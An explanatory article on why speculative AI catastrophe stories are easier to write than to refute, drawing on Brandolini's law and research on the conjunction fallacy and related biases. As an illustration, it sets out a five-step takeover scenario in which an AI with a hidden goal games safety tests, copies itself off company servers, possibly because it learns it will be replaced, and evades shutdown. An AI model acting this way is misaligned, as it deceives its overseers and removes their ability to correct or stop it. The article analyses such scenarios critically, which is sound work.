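# The asymmetry between constructing and refuting speculative AI risk narratives

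## What is the asymmetry between telling and refuting a risk story?

Speculative narratives about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) take less effort to construct than to refute. In an afternoon, one person can write a story in which AI causes a catastrophe. Another person may need months to check whether the story could come true, because its events involve computer security, economics, politics and the behaviour of systems that nobody has built yet. Even if the checker finds a mistake, the worry behind the story usually remains, because AI might still cause a catastrophe in some other way.

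*AI takeover*, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, has never happened. People who argue about it can't count past cases, as they could with road accidents, so they rely heavily on stories about how it might happen. Such a story, also called a *scenario* or narrative, is an ordered account of events that leads from the present to a stated outcome.

### A five-step example

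Anyone could write the following scenario without doing research.

1. A company trains an AI system that can do the work of its best researchers.
2. During training the system acquires a goal that the company did not intend. It recognises safety tests and behaves well in them.
3. A competitor is close behind, so the company lets the system run its data centres with almost no human checking.
4. The system copies itself onto computers that the company does not control.
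5. The copies earn money, pay people to work for them and take over essential services, until no government can switch them off.

Each item is a *step*, an event that must happen or an assumption that must be true for the outcome to follow. The story is about ninety words long. To check the copying in step 4 alone, a security engineer would want to know how large the system's files are, what traffic leaves the data centre, who would notice it, and which outside computers could run a copy. The story includes none of these details, which vary from company to company and concern a system that does not exist yet.

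### What a critic may be trying to refute

A critic of this scenario may be trying to refute one step, the whole scenario, or the *general claim* that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe by some route. A *route* is one way the catastrophe could come about, and a scenario describes a single route. These targets differ greatly in how hard they are to refute, and a larger target isn't always harder.

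Each step is a bounded question. It may be hard, but the critic knows which experts to ask and has some idea of when the work is finished. Engineers can assess the copying step, while the hidden goal in step 2 is an open research problem that nobody can promise to resolve by a given date. In both cases the answer tends to be a matter of degree. For example, a security engineer is more likely to report that copying would be difficult than that it is impossible.

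Refuting the whole scenario should in principle take no more work than refuting its weakest step, because all five steps must hold and the critic can choose which one to attack. But this achieves little, because the author can repair the story, for example by having the system persuade an employee to copy it instead of copying itself. How much such a repair helps depends on how the probabilities of the steps and alternative routes combine. It would be more useful to assess how credible the scenario is, but that takes months, because the critic has to examine all five steps and the links between them.

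A critic of the general claim has no list of steps to go through. They have to deal with routes to catastrophe that nobody has written down, which may be very different from the familiar ones. *Slopworld 2035*, a story with an analysis attached, starts from the observation that AI catastrophe scenarios tend to assume an AI much smarter than the best humans. In its own scenario, the AI is dumber than people, and hype, overconfidence, greed and anti-intellectualism ruin humanity. If a critic proved that no AI system will ever match the best human researchers, that would rule out step 1 of the example and many other takeover scenarios, but the route in *Slopworld 2035* would still be possible.

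The assumption of superhuman ability is a *shared premise*, one that many routes depend on. Refuting a shared premise is much more efficient than refuting scenarios one at a time, but it doesn't refute any route that works without that premise.

### One example against every case

The difference in effort between telling and refuting a risk story is partly logical. The general claim is that at least one route leads to catastrophe, so one true example is enough to establish it. Refuting the claim requires showing that no route does.

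Karl Popper, the twentieth-century philosopher of science, emphasized this difference. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, nobody can conclusively verify a universal statement such as "all swans are white", but one black swan shows that it is false. The reverse is true of "unicorns exist", which one unicorn would verify but which nobody can refute by looking in one place and finding none, since there may be unicorns elsewhere. The forum thread *Karl Popper summoning demons* quotes an example from Popper, the claim that there is a finite series of Latin couplets that makes the Devil appear if someone pronounces it properly at a certain time and place. One success would verify this claim, but no number of failed attempts would refute it. Popper classed it as metaphysical, outside empirical science, though he did not think such statements were meaningless or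 useless.

The general claim about AI resembles the unicorn claim in its form, but the comparison can mislead in several ways.

A plausible written scenario does not show that a route to catastrophe exists. Proposing one takes little work, but proof takes a lot for both sides. An author who wanted to prove the general claim from the five-step example would have to defend all five steps, which is at least as much work as checking them.

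A critic can sometimes rule out every case without examining each one. Physicists do not inspect each new design for a perpetual motion machine, because the conservation of energy excludes them all. A comparable principle for AI systems would settle the general claim just as quickly, but nobody has one. A critic can also narrow the question. For example, a team of engineers could work piece by piece on the claim that no route to the harm runs through a particular system before the end of next year.

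Finally, many critics hold that catastrophe is very unlikely, not that it is impossible. They need only show that all the routes taken together have a low probability. This claim is weaker than ∀r ¬C(r), but it still covers every route, including those nobody has thought of.

In mathematics, by contrast, checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, which can take years. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on which tasks AI systems learn most easily, gives sudoku as an everyday example. The solver has to try many candidates, while anyone can check a completed grid at a glance. Adding two 900-digit numbers is about as much work to check as to do. For some tasks, though, checking is harder than proposing. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and the advice to "eat only bison and broccoli" takes a second to give and years to test on a population.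 The five-step scenario is also harder to check than to propose.

The reason is that a proof contains the grounds for each line, and fixed rules determine how one line can follow from another. The rules are so exact that mathematicians now use a program, Lean, to check proofs written by AI systems, as Cunningham (2025) points out in *LLM verification*. No such rule leads from step 2 of the example to step 3. Readers have to work out for themselves why a company would stop checking a system, and whether the tests it passed would have made the company more confident or more suspicious. The scenario is closer to a conjecture than to a proof. Pierre de Fermat stated his last theorem in a sentence around 1637, and mathematicians did not prove it until the 1990s.

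### Brandolini's law

This difference in effort is popularly known as Brandolini's law, or the bullshit asymmetry principle. In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini wrote on Twitter that the energy needed to refute bullshit is "an order of magnitude bigger" than the energy needed to produce it. According to the blog post *bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), Brandolini had been reading the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* just before he watched the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi and the journalist Marco Travaglio attack each other on television. The remark became popular after someone posted a picture of his presentation at the XP2014 conference in May 2014.

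*Slopaganda* (2025), a paper on propaganda and generative AI, calls the original statement of Brandolini's law "a facetious tweet", so its factor of ten should not be treated as a serious estimate. The newsletter article *Brandolini's Law* describes the law as a general observation that is sometimes wrong, and offers the safer claim that bullshit often takes more energy to refute than to create. No published measurement of the ratio has been found, only anecdotes. Jeff Yates, a journalist at Radio-Canada who covers disinformation, said that he spent three days checking a COVID-19 video that had taken its maker fifteen minutes. With eight-hour days, that is a ratio of nearly a hundred to one. But this is a single case, which Yates told because it was extreme, and his three days included interviewing experts and writing a readable article.

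The writer Elliot Temple rejects the law. On a reference page also titled *Brandolini's Law*, he argues that criticism is generally easier than creation, because one decisive error refutes an idea no matter how much work went into it. He attributes the opposite intuition to a view of debate in which supporting points add up to a score. Temple is right about a specific scenario as written, since one false step is enough to refute it. His argument has less force against the general claim of risk, because an error in one route to harm doesn't affect the others. It also requires a decisive error, which critics can seldom demonstrate in a claim about the future.

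AI tools may also be changing the ratio. In *AI and Brandolini's Hell Loop*, a software engineer recalls answering uninformed objections by asking people to show their work, at which point most gave up. Now they ask a language model to make their case, and it returns a long document that looks like a serious rebuttal. When the engineer lists the errors, they ask the model to answer those too, so each further round takes them almost no effort. This is one engineer's experience in workplace disputes, with no figures. The same tools can also help the person checking. Cunningham predicts that documents will come with a list of checks by language models, including checks for factual accuracy and logical consistency. Such checks would catch a wrong date or a contradiction in a scenario, but they would not settle what a future company will do when a competitor is close behind.

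People often quote Brandolini's law against AI risk scenarios, but it only partly fits them. The law is usually applied to false statements of fact, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism. Evidence against that claim already exists, and the debunker has to collect and explain it. Step 5 of the example, in which the copies become impossible to switch off, describes an event that may or may not happen, so there is no record of it to find. A critic can give reasons to think it improbable, but often cannot show that it is false.

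The word "bullshit" fits badly too. In the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which *The Polite Liar* (2025) sets out, a liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what is true. Bullshit is defined by this disregard for truth, not by falsity. Someone who writes a risk scenario may have spent a year on the sources and marked every guess as a guess. A critic who quotes Brandolini's law at such an author is assuming carelessness, and ought to demonstrate it first. Even a careful author's scenario isn't easy to check unless the author writes down the grounds for each step, so that the checker doesn't have to reconstruct them. An author who leaves them out can treat the job as done and wait for others to disprove the result. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) connects this shift in the burden of proof with Brandolini's law.

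### Scenario, forecast and argument

Refuting a risk story takes more work when it is unclear what the author has asserted. A scenario is an ordered account of events, and its author claims only that things could happen this way. A *forecast* is a statement that an event will happen, or has a given probability of happening, by a given date. An *argument* is a set of premises offered as reasons for a conclusion. The same material can appear in any of these forms, and each form is open to different objections.

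| Form | The five-step example in this form | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The five steps, in order | A step that could not happen, or two steps that could not both happen |
| Forecast | "There is a 20% probability that by the end of 2030 a leading AI company will let an AI system run its data centres without human approval." | The record: if the author gives 20% to many events, far more or far fewer than a fifth of them happen |
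| Argument | "Companies cannot tell which goals training produces. Competition makes them use the systems anyway. So sooner or later a company will give power to a system with a dangerous goal." | A false premise, or a conclusion that does not follow from the premises |

Suppose one text contains all of this without marking which sentence belongs to which form. A critic shows that the copying in step 4 could not work as described, and the author answers that the story was an illustration and the argument stands. Another critic attacks the premise about competition, but readers are still thinking about the copies on the outside computers. A third waits until 2031, points out that no company has handed over its data centres, and is told that the text was a scenario, not a prediction.

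Any of these answers may be honest. An author can firmly believe the argument and care little about the details of the plot. But because the author hasn't said in advance which objections would count, a thorough critic has to do the work of answering every reading of the text. The confusion can also hurt the author, when a critic mistakes a detail invented to keep the plot moving for a confident prediction.

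Authors can avoid some of this by keeping the story separate from the analysis. *Slopworld 2035* labels its story and its "detailed analysis" as separate, so a reader can find the plot far-fetched and still take the analysis seriously. This separation is harder to maintain when the story has dates. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, dates its events and supports some of them with separate forecasts, so a reader has to work out whether each date is a prediction or was only needed for the story.

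## Why are catastrophe scenarios easy to write and easy to believe?

A scenario writer knows the ending from the start. The five-step example could be written backwards from copies that no government can switch off, with only one acceptable cause needed for each step. A checker has to work forwards, judging how likely the writer's choice is at each step among all the possibilities, including some the writer never considered. At step 3, for example, a company with a competitor close behind might let the system run its data centres, but it might also delay its product, buy the competitor, or hand over only the cooling.

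Authors can also fill gaps with assumptions. If a reader objects that somebody would notice the copying in step 4, the author can add that the system sends its files out slowly, mixed in with the company's nightly backups. That sentence takes a minute to write, but checking it would take a security engineer much longer.

The author also doesn't have to say which details the story depends on. Suppose the copying happens on a Friday and the copies go to a data centre in Iceland. The story would work just as well on a Tuesday in Norway, but it would not work without the backups, because then somebody would notice. Since the text doesn't mark this difference, a critic might spend a week showing that Iceland has no spare computers, and the author could fix the story by changing one word.

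This freedom makes scenarios easy to write, but it doesn't explain why readers believe them. The main explanations come from psychology experiments about bank tellers, diplomacy, football and heart attacks. None of the experiments in this section used an AI scenario, so applying their results to one is an inference. Other researchers have tested how people respond to AI risk messages.

### The conjunction fallacy

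Adding a detail to a story can't make it more probable. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), because every case in which both A and B happen is also a case in which A happens. For example, an AI system can't be more likely to both copy itself and hire people than to copy itself. Someone who judges a combination of events more likely than one of those events commits the *conjunction fallacy*.

The best-known demonstration is the Linda problem. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described Linda to 142 students as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They then asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most of the students (85%) chose the second answer, even though every feminist bank teller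 is a bank teller. According to Tversky and Kahneman, people answer by judging how well each description resembles Linda. "Bank teller" fits her badly, and adding feminism improves the fit.

Another of their experiments is closer to AI scenarios because it asked professionals about world events. In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that, in the same year, Russia would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, so the combination was rated more than three times as probable even though it includes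 the suspension.

No forecaster saw both versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The forecasters who read about Poland may have learned of a way a diplomatic break could happen that the others had overlooked. If so, their estimate could be the more sensible one, and the other group would have guessed too low because it couldn't think of a cause. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which is wrong. The same uncertainty applies when someone becomes more worried after reading an AI scenario. The details may have misled them, or they may have learned of a danger they had missed.

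Adding a motive can have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman told 171 students about Mr. P., a businessman with a conviction for smuggling who is under police investigation, and asked them to rank the conclusions the police might reach by how likely they were. Half the students saw the statement "Mr. P. killed one of his employees", and 23% of them ranked it above the possibility that he is a drug addict. The other half saw a version that added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, and 50% of them ranked it above drug addiction. In similar problems, motives tended to raise the judged probability of an act when they explained it well, seemed fairly likely, and would not have occurred to the reader unprompted.

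A scenario writer could use this in step 4 by having the system copy itself because it has read an email about plans to replace it. Adding the motive makes the step sound more convincing, but it excludes every case in which the system copies itself for another reason. Tversky and Kahneman made the same point about lawyers, who can make a case more convincing by guessing at a motive, even though the guess can only lower the probability that the whole account is true.

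### Does the fallacy survive its critics?

Perhaps the students understood "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by having 119 other students rate the probability of each statement on a nine-point scale, which gives less reason to read it that way. Still, 82% of them rated the feminist bank teller higher. The error rate fell to 56% when the question was posed as a hypothetical $10 bet on one of the two statements, and it was 36% among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

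According to Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer made the broader objection that many biases could be "made to disappear" if researchers asked about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins is sympathetic to this approach, but much less so to the attempt to discredit Kahneman and Tversky's findings.

The 1983 paper also contains evidence for Gigerenzer's view. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate how many men in a British Columbia health survey had had a heart attack, and how many both were over 55 and had had a heart attack. The second figure can't be higher than the first, but the share of students who made it higher varied a great deal with the wording of the question.

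| How the students gave their estimates | Number of students | Share who made the error |
|---|---|---|
| As percentages | 147 | 65% |
| As percentages, after estimating the percentage over 55 | 159 | 31% |
| As numbers out of 100 men | 117 | 25% |
| As numbers out of 100 men, after estimating the number over 55 | 360 | 11% |

Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, who shared Gigerenzer's view, later ran joint experiments to settle the dispute, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In their 2001 report, the error persisted in some frequency versions of the Linda problem but not in others, and the two sides still disagreed about what this meant. In 2021 Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated part of that work with 1,032 participants and found the effect for Linda but not for a second character, James.

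The fallacy therefore seems to be real, but how often people commit it seems to depend on the material. Tversky and Kahneman warned that they had designed their problems to produce errors, so their results don't show how common such errors are. We can't conclude from the 85% figure that 85% of readers will misjudge a given AI scenario.

It is also unclear whether frequencies would help a reader of AI scenarios. The men in the health survey can be counted, but there is only one future. A reader could imagine a hundred possible futures and ask in how many of them the company hands over its data centres, and in how many of those the system then copies itself. This would make it obvious that the second number can't exceed the first, but both numbers would still be guesses.

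### The simulation heuristic

There have been no AI takeovers to count, so one way people judge how likely one is is to try to imagine it. *The Simulation Heuristic* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1981) proposed that people often answer questions about events by running a kind of mental simulation, and that the more easily the simulation reaches an outcome, the more probable the outcome seems.

Kahneman and Tversky's evidence came from stories about the past. Students read about Mr. Jones, who dies when a teenager on drugs hits Mr. Jones's car at a junction. In one version, he had left work at the usual time but taken an unusual route. In the other, he had left early and taken his regular route. The students then completed the sentence "If only...", as his family might have done. When the route was unusual, 33 students changed the route and 2 changed the departure time. When the time was unusual,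 8 changed the route and 16 changed the time. Nobody wished that Mr. Jones had reached the junction two or three seconds earlier, although that would have saved him. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people find it easy to imagine an unusual detail replaced by a normal one, which they called a downhill change, and hard to imagine a surprising or arbitrary change.

In Kahneman and Tversky's account, a good scenario gets from the present to its outcome through events that mostly run "downhill", meaning that each seems to follow naturally from what came before. In step 3 of the five-step example, the close competitor makes it seem natural for the company to relax its checks. Kahneman and Tversky added, from informal observation, that a scenario's plausibility depends much more on its weakest link than on the number of links. If they are right, a reader who finds nothing far-fetched in a twenty-step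 story will hardly notice that it has more places to go wrong than a five-step one.

They also expected people to underestimate outcomes that arise gradually, and to favour outcomes with one plausible scenario over those that could happen in many unlikely ways. They presented both biases as hypotheses and said research was lacking. The second could make one vivid AI takeover story seem too probable, or make takeover in general seem too improbable to a reader who finds each route far-fetched and doesn't consider their combined probability. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has itself warned about the simulation heuristic.

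In a chapter of the *Blackwell Handbook of Judgment and Decision Making*, Keren and Teigen suggest that many of Kahneman and Tversky's problems persuaded readers because they were easy to imagine, so the simulation heuristic may have helped make this field of psychology popular. The experiments with Linda and the forecasters produced quantitative results, but for AI scenarios the heuristic is still mainly a plausible explanation of what people seem to do.

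### Imagining and explaining an outcome

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) tested more directly whether imagining an event changes how likely it seems. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his victory as more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of its results over the season showed no such effect. In both experiments, some students also had to explain the outcome they imagined, which had no additional effect.

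In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), Derek Koehler reviewed experiments in which people explained or imagined a possibility, and found that doing so made them more confident it was true. In his account, they temporarily assume the possibility is true and ask how well it would explain the evidence. This changes how they see the problem, weigh evidence and search for information, so they pay less attention to alternatives. Any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should therefore have the same effect. Later researchers, including Hirt and Markman as well as Tešić and Hahn, describe the effect as a consistent finding.

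Reading a scenario is a task of this kind. To follow step 3 of the example, a reader has to suppose that the hidden goal in step 2 exists, and by step 5 they are supposing four things at once. Authors may be affected more than readers, since they spend far longer treating the outcome as true while they look for ways to reach it. The same would apply to someone who spends a month explaining how the arrival of advanced AI goes well. Explaining an outcome can also raise confidence for good reasons, when it brings real evidence to light, but Carroll's students only imagined a result and received no new evidence about the election.

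### Support theory and lists of dangers

Catastrophe can also seem more likely when an author lists several ways in which it could happen. Tversky and Koehler explained this effect in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, so two descriptions of one event can receive different probabilities. The judged probability of a hypothesis A against its alternative B is

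P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s, the support, is the strength of the evidence that a person sees for a description. Suppose that "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 2 for some reader, and "no AI catastrophe" a support of 8. The reader's probability of catastrophe is 2/10, or 20%. If an author replaces "an AI catastrophe" with a list of an engineered pandemic, an attack on power grids, an AI takeover and any other AI catastrophe, the support might rise to 4. The probability is now 4/12, or 33%, although the list covers exactly the same events. Listing the ways in which things could go well would raise the other support and push the probability down again.

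Naming possibilities separately raises the total probability that doctors give them. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, asked 59 doctors at Stanford about a young woman with abdominal pain. One group gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and put the last at 50% on average. The other group's list also named appendicitis and two other diseases, and these three plus "none of the above" received 69% in total. This group put gastroenteritis at 16%, compared with 31% in the first group. In another experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv each judged one of four possible outcomes for a heart attack patient, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. Exactly one of the outcomes must occur, so the four averages should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%.

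When there were only two possibilities, the excess vanished. Among 149 medical students in Toronto, those who judged the chance that the same patient would survive the hospital stay gave 78% on average, and those who judged the chance of death gave 21%. This fits the theory, which predicts that the two will add up to 100%. It also suggests that people don't simply overrate whatever outcome the experimenter asks about. But *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports other experiments in which the two probabilities don't add up to 100%, and proposes extending the theory to allow for them.

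A longer list of dangers can improve an estimate by reminding readers of a real route to catastrophe they had forgotten, as the Stanford doctors may have forgotten appendicitis until they saw it on the page. But the list can distort the estimate when an author describes the dangers in detail and covers everything else with a phrase such as "or we are lucky". Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail. By the same reasoning, a list of ways AI safeguards could fail should come with a list of ways they could work.

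### Absorption in a story

Scenarios written as fiction can also persuade by absorbing the reader. In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published experiments on being absorbed in a story, which they called transportation. In one of their stories, a psychiatric patient kills a little girl in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs agreed with the story and the fewer "false notes", or parts that seemed false, they found. Labelling the story as fact or fiction generally made no difference.

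The last result suggests that calling an AI scenario an illustration won't stop absorbed readers from adopting beliefs from it, if such scenarios affect people as the mall story did. Absorption should matter less for a bare list like the five-step example than for a story with characters and scenes. Green and Brock's stories were about the present-day world, though, where readers already have opinions and experience to compare with the plot, so it is hard to say whether a story about unfamiliar technology would persuade people more or less.

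### A warning from a proponent of AI risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most prominent proponents of the view that AI could kill everyone, described several of these errors in essays from 2007. He retold the experiment with the forecasters in *Conjunction Fallacy*. He also argued that each detail in a story is a burden because it needs its own support. His example was a prediction about a war fought with nanotechnology, in which China rejects an international agreement. He wrote that readers should stop at "China" and ask how the author could know that. Asking the same question of most AI scenarios would remove a good deal from them, starting with company names and dates.

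Yudkowsky also criticised people who bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* when someone mentions advanced AI, which he called generalising from fictional evidence. A film's events come from its writers' judgement of what makes a good film, not from observation. Even a careful novelist has to choose one outcome at each point and can't present a range of outcomes with a probability for each. Showing one future also draws attention away from futures that have nothing in common with it. Yudkowsky was partly complaining that such films misrepresent the danger, so he wasn't arguing that the danger is small.

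These essays make it harder to claim that people worry about AI only because they have never heard of the conjunction fallacy, but they don't show that Yudkowsky or anyone else avoids it. Over a third of the graduate students who had taken several statistics courses still made the error on the Linda problem.

### Reassuring stories

A writer could produce a reassuring scenario as quickly as the five-step example. A company trains a powerful AI system, and its tests reveal a goal that nobody intended. Engineers remove the goal, competitors adopt their method, and governments make it compulsory. Each event follows from the one before. But the writer has assumed that the tests work, with no more evidence than the five-step example gives for assuming the opposite in step 2.

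Kahneman and Tversky thought that the simulation heuristic could be especially harmful in planning, because a plan is a series of plausible steps and people expect each one to succeed. Suppose a safety plan can fail in 100 independent ways, each with a probability of 1%. Someone who imagines the plan step by step will picture it working, because each failure looks negligible, but the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

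An AI takeover is also a plan that can fail in many ways. The system in the five-step example has to copy itself unnoticed, earn money, find people willing to work for it, and keep control of essential services while governments try to stop it. Readers who imagine this step by step may overrate its chances, just as they would the safety plan's. The biases that Kahneman and Tversky described don't clearly favour either story. A taste for dramatic turning points would make the catastrophe more convincing, while the ease of imagining a return to normal would help the story in which the engineers fix the problem.

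## Why does refuting one step settle so little?

Suppose a critic spends months proving that one step of a scenario can't happen. The scenario as written is now false, but how much this lowers the probability of a catastrophe depends on what else could cause one. Simple arithmetic shows how much difference the proof makes. The probabilities are chosen to make the sums easy to follow and don't estimate any real risk.

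### Steps and repairs

If a scenario has eight steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier steps have happened, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%. If a critic proves one step impossible, the probability falls to zero. If the critic only shows that a step has a 40% chance instead of 80%, it falls to about 8%.

But many steps can happen in more than one way. Suppose one of the eight steps is the copying from the five-step example. The system has a 60% chance of managing to copy itself and, independently, a 50% chance of persuading an employee to do it, so the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%. A security engineer then proves that the system can't copy itself. The step still has a 50% chance of happening through the employee, which gives the whole scenario a probability of 0.8⁷ × 0.5, or about 10%. The engineer has refuted the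 scenario as written but removed less than half of the probability that something very like it will happen.

### Routes and shared premises

The general claim covers every route, so its critics must consider how the routes combine. Suppose there are ten independent routes, each with a 2% chance of leading to catastrophe. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. A critic who rules out one route, for example by showing that an AI system couldn't build the nanotechnology it requires, lowers the total to 16.6%.

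Suppose instead that all ten routes depend on a shared premise, that AI systems will have goals opposed to ours, and that this premise has a 20% chance of being true. If it is true, each route has an independent 20% chance. The total is 0.2 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or 17.9%. This is almost the same as before, but a critic can now refute all ten routes by refuting the premise.

| What the critic achieves | Total with ten independent routes | Total with a shared premise |
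|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 18.3% | 17.9% |
| Rules out one route | 16.6% | 17.3% |
| Rules out five routes | 9.6% | 13.4% |
| Halves the probability of the premise | (no shared premise) | 8.9% |

When all ten routes share a premise, ruling out one route achieves even less, because if the premise is true, one of the other nine will probably work anyway. Halving the probability of the premise lowers the total probability more than ruling out seven of the routes. A critic who wants to lower the total should therefore look for premises that many routes share. These premises tend to be the hardest to study, as with the question of which goals AI systems will acquire.

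Some routes may also be much more likely than others. If one has a 10% chance and nine others have 1% each, the combined chance is 17.8%, and ruling out the most likely route lowers it to 8.6%. A critic who picks that route to refute can therefore cut the risk by about half.

### When the strongest route fails

These calculations assume that ruling out one route doesn't change the probability of the others. That assumption would be wrong if the author had presented the refuted route as the strongest, because its failure is also evidence about the author's judgement.

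Suppose a reader thinks the author is equally likely to be a good or a poor judge of routes to catastrophe. If the author is a good judge, the other nine routes have a combined probability of 30%, and the author's favourite has an 80% chance of surviving expert scrutiny. If the author is a poor judge, the figures are 3% and 20%. Before the scrutiny, the reader should put the combined probability of the other nine routes at 16.5%. If the favourite fails, the chance that the author is a good judge falls from 50% to 20%, and the combined probability of the other nine falls to 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 3%, or 8.4%. This is roughly half the earlier figure, even though the critic hasn't examined any of those nine routes.

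How much a refutation matters depends on why the author chose the refuted route. Authors often pick a route because it is easy to explain, and its failure is then weak evidence against the others. The same is true if the critic chose the least plausible of ten published scenarios. Authors could help by stating in advance which route they consider most probable, although their case would then lose more if that route were refuted.

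### The multiple-stage fallacy

A critic can also accept that every step is possible, give each one a probability, and multiply the probabilities. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a well-known estimate of AI risk this way. Yudkowsky warns that the method can make almost anything look unlikely, including things that go on to happen, and calls this the multiple-stage fallacy.

The forum page *multiple stage fallacy* illustrates the fallacy with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to less than 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a chance of at most 25% for the last two together, while prediction markets gave Trump 75%. The page notes that Trump's eventual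 win doesn't show the original 2% was wrong, since unlikely things happen. It criticizes the 25% because Silver had not allowed for how much passing four stages would reveal about Trump's chances in the other two.

The probability of each step in a scenario has to assume that all the earlier steps have happened. In Yudkowsky's diagnosis, which Jeff Kaufman quotes in the blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), the main error is not doing this fully, because people find it hard to imagine how much it would change their minds. For example, suppose oversight at AI companies is equally likely to be poor or good, and each step of a five-step scenario has a 90% chance if oversight is poor and a 10% chance if it is good. Someone who considers each step separately will give it 50%, and multiplying the five probabilities gives about 3%. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵, or about 30%,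 because if the first few steps happen, oversight is almost certainly poor.

Yudkowsky adds that people overlook alternative ways of reaching a stage, and that they avoid extreme probabilities. If someone divides an event with a 50% chance into ten stages, the stages need an average probability of about 93%. A cautious person who never goes above 80% gets at most 11% for the whole event. A motivated sceptic can push the result lower by dividing the stages further. According to the forum page, people who have read about the conjunction fallacy may find such calculations especially persuasive.

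Yudkowsky had called one of Kaufman's posts an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. The post estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier stages, that he knew of no alternative route likely enough to matter, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He admitted that it is hard to imagine that the earlier stages really happened, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. But he defended the method in general. Businesses use it to estimate how many people will complete a series of steps, such as those leading to a purchase, and he thought it worked much better than guessing the total.

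Those businesses can check their figures against thousands of customers, which nobody can do for an AI catastrophe. Still, Yudkowsky's conclusion that stepwise estimates are "a doomed methodology" goes further than his evidence. The multiplication rule for conditional probabilities is a theorem. His objections concern the numbers people put into it, and one bad forecast and one disputed blog post can't show how often those numbers are badly wrong. When a critic multiplies eight steps and gets 1%, it is sensible to check whether each figure assumes the earlier steps have happened and allows for alternatives.

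The error can also run in the opposite direction, as the forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out. An author can inflate a risk by listing routes as easily as a critic can shrink it by listing steps. For example, someone who is reluctant to give any route less than 2% will reach 64% after listing fifty independent routes.

### When one error is enough

Elliot Temple rejects Brandolini's law and thinks critics have an easier task than it implies. In his April 2026 essay *Arguments Should Be Decisive Criticisms*, he argues that errors take priority over merits. An aeroplane can have any number of good features and still crash because of one mistake in its engine. He calls a criticism decisive if it contradicts the idea, so that nobody can consistently accept both. According to the reference page *Brandolini's Law*, if an author gives no support for a claim,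 the critic can simply ask for a source or reasons. The page acknowledges that clear counterexamples aren't always available and that checking made-up sources can take real research.

Of the three things a critic might try to refute, Temple's argument works best against the whole scenario as written, because one false step is enough to refute it. It works against a single step only if the step is a definite claim. If the author claims that the system's files fit on a laptop, and they are a hundred times too large, the step is false. But if the engineer's answer is that copying would be difficult, that doesn't contradict the step, and Temple's method helps little.

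His argument fails for the general claim, because no single counterexample can refute it, just as none can refute the claim that unicorns exist. A decisive error in one argument for the general claim shows only that this argument gives no reason to believe it. Temple could answer that an idea without reasons deserves no attention, and the critic would then have won the debate easily. But the critic would first have to find a decisive error in every argument for the claim, and even that wouldn't show that AI is safe.

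A commenter on the essay objected that people can criticise criticisms too, so a critic can't know a refutation is decisive without knowing that no good reply will ever appear. Temple answered that he means decisive on present knowledge and open to revision. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it means a decisive refutation can still turn out to be wrong.

### Why the risk never reaches zero

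Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how the possibility of such a mistake affects very low estimates of risk. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

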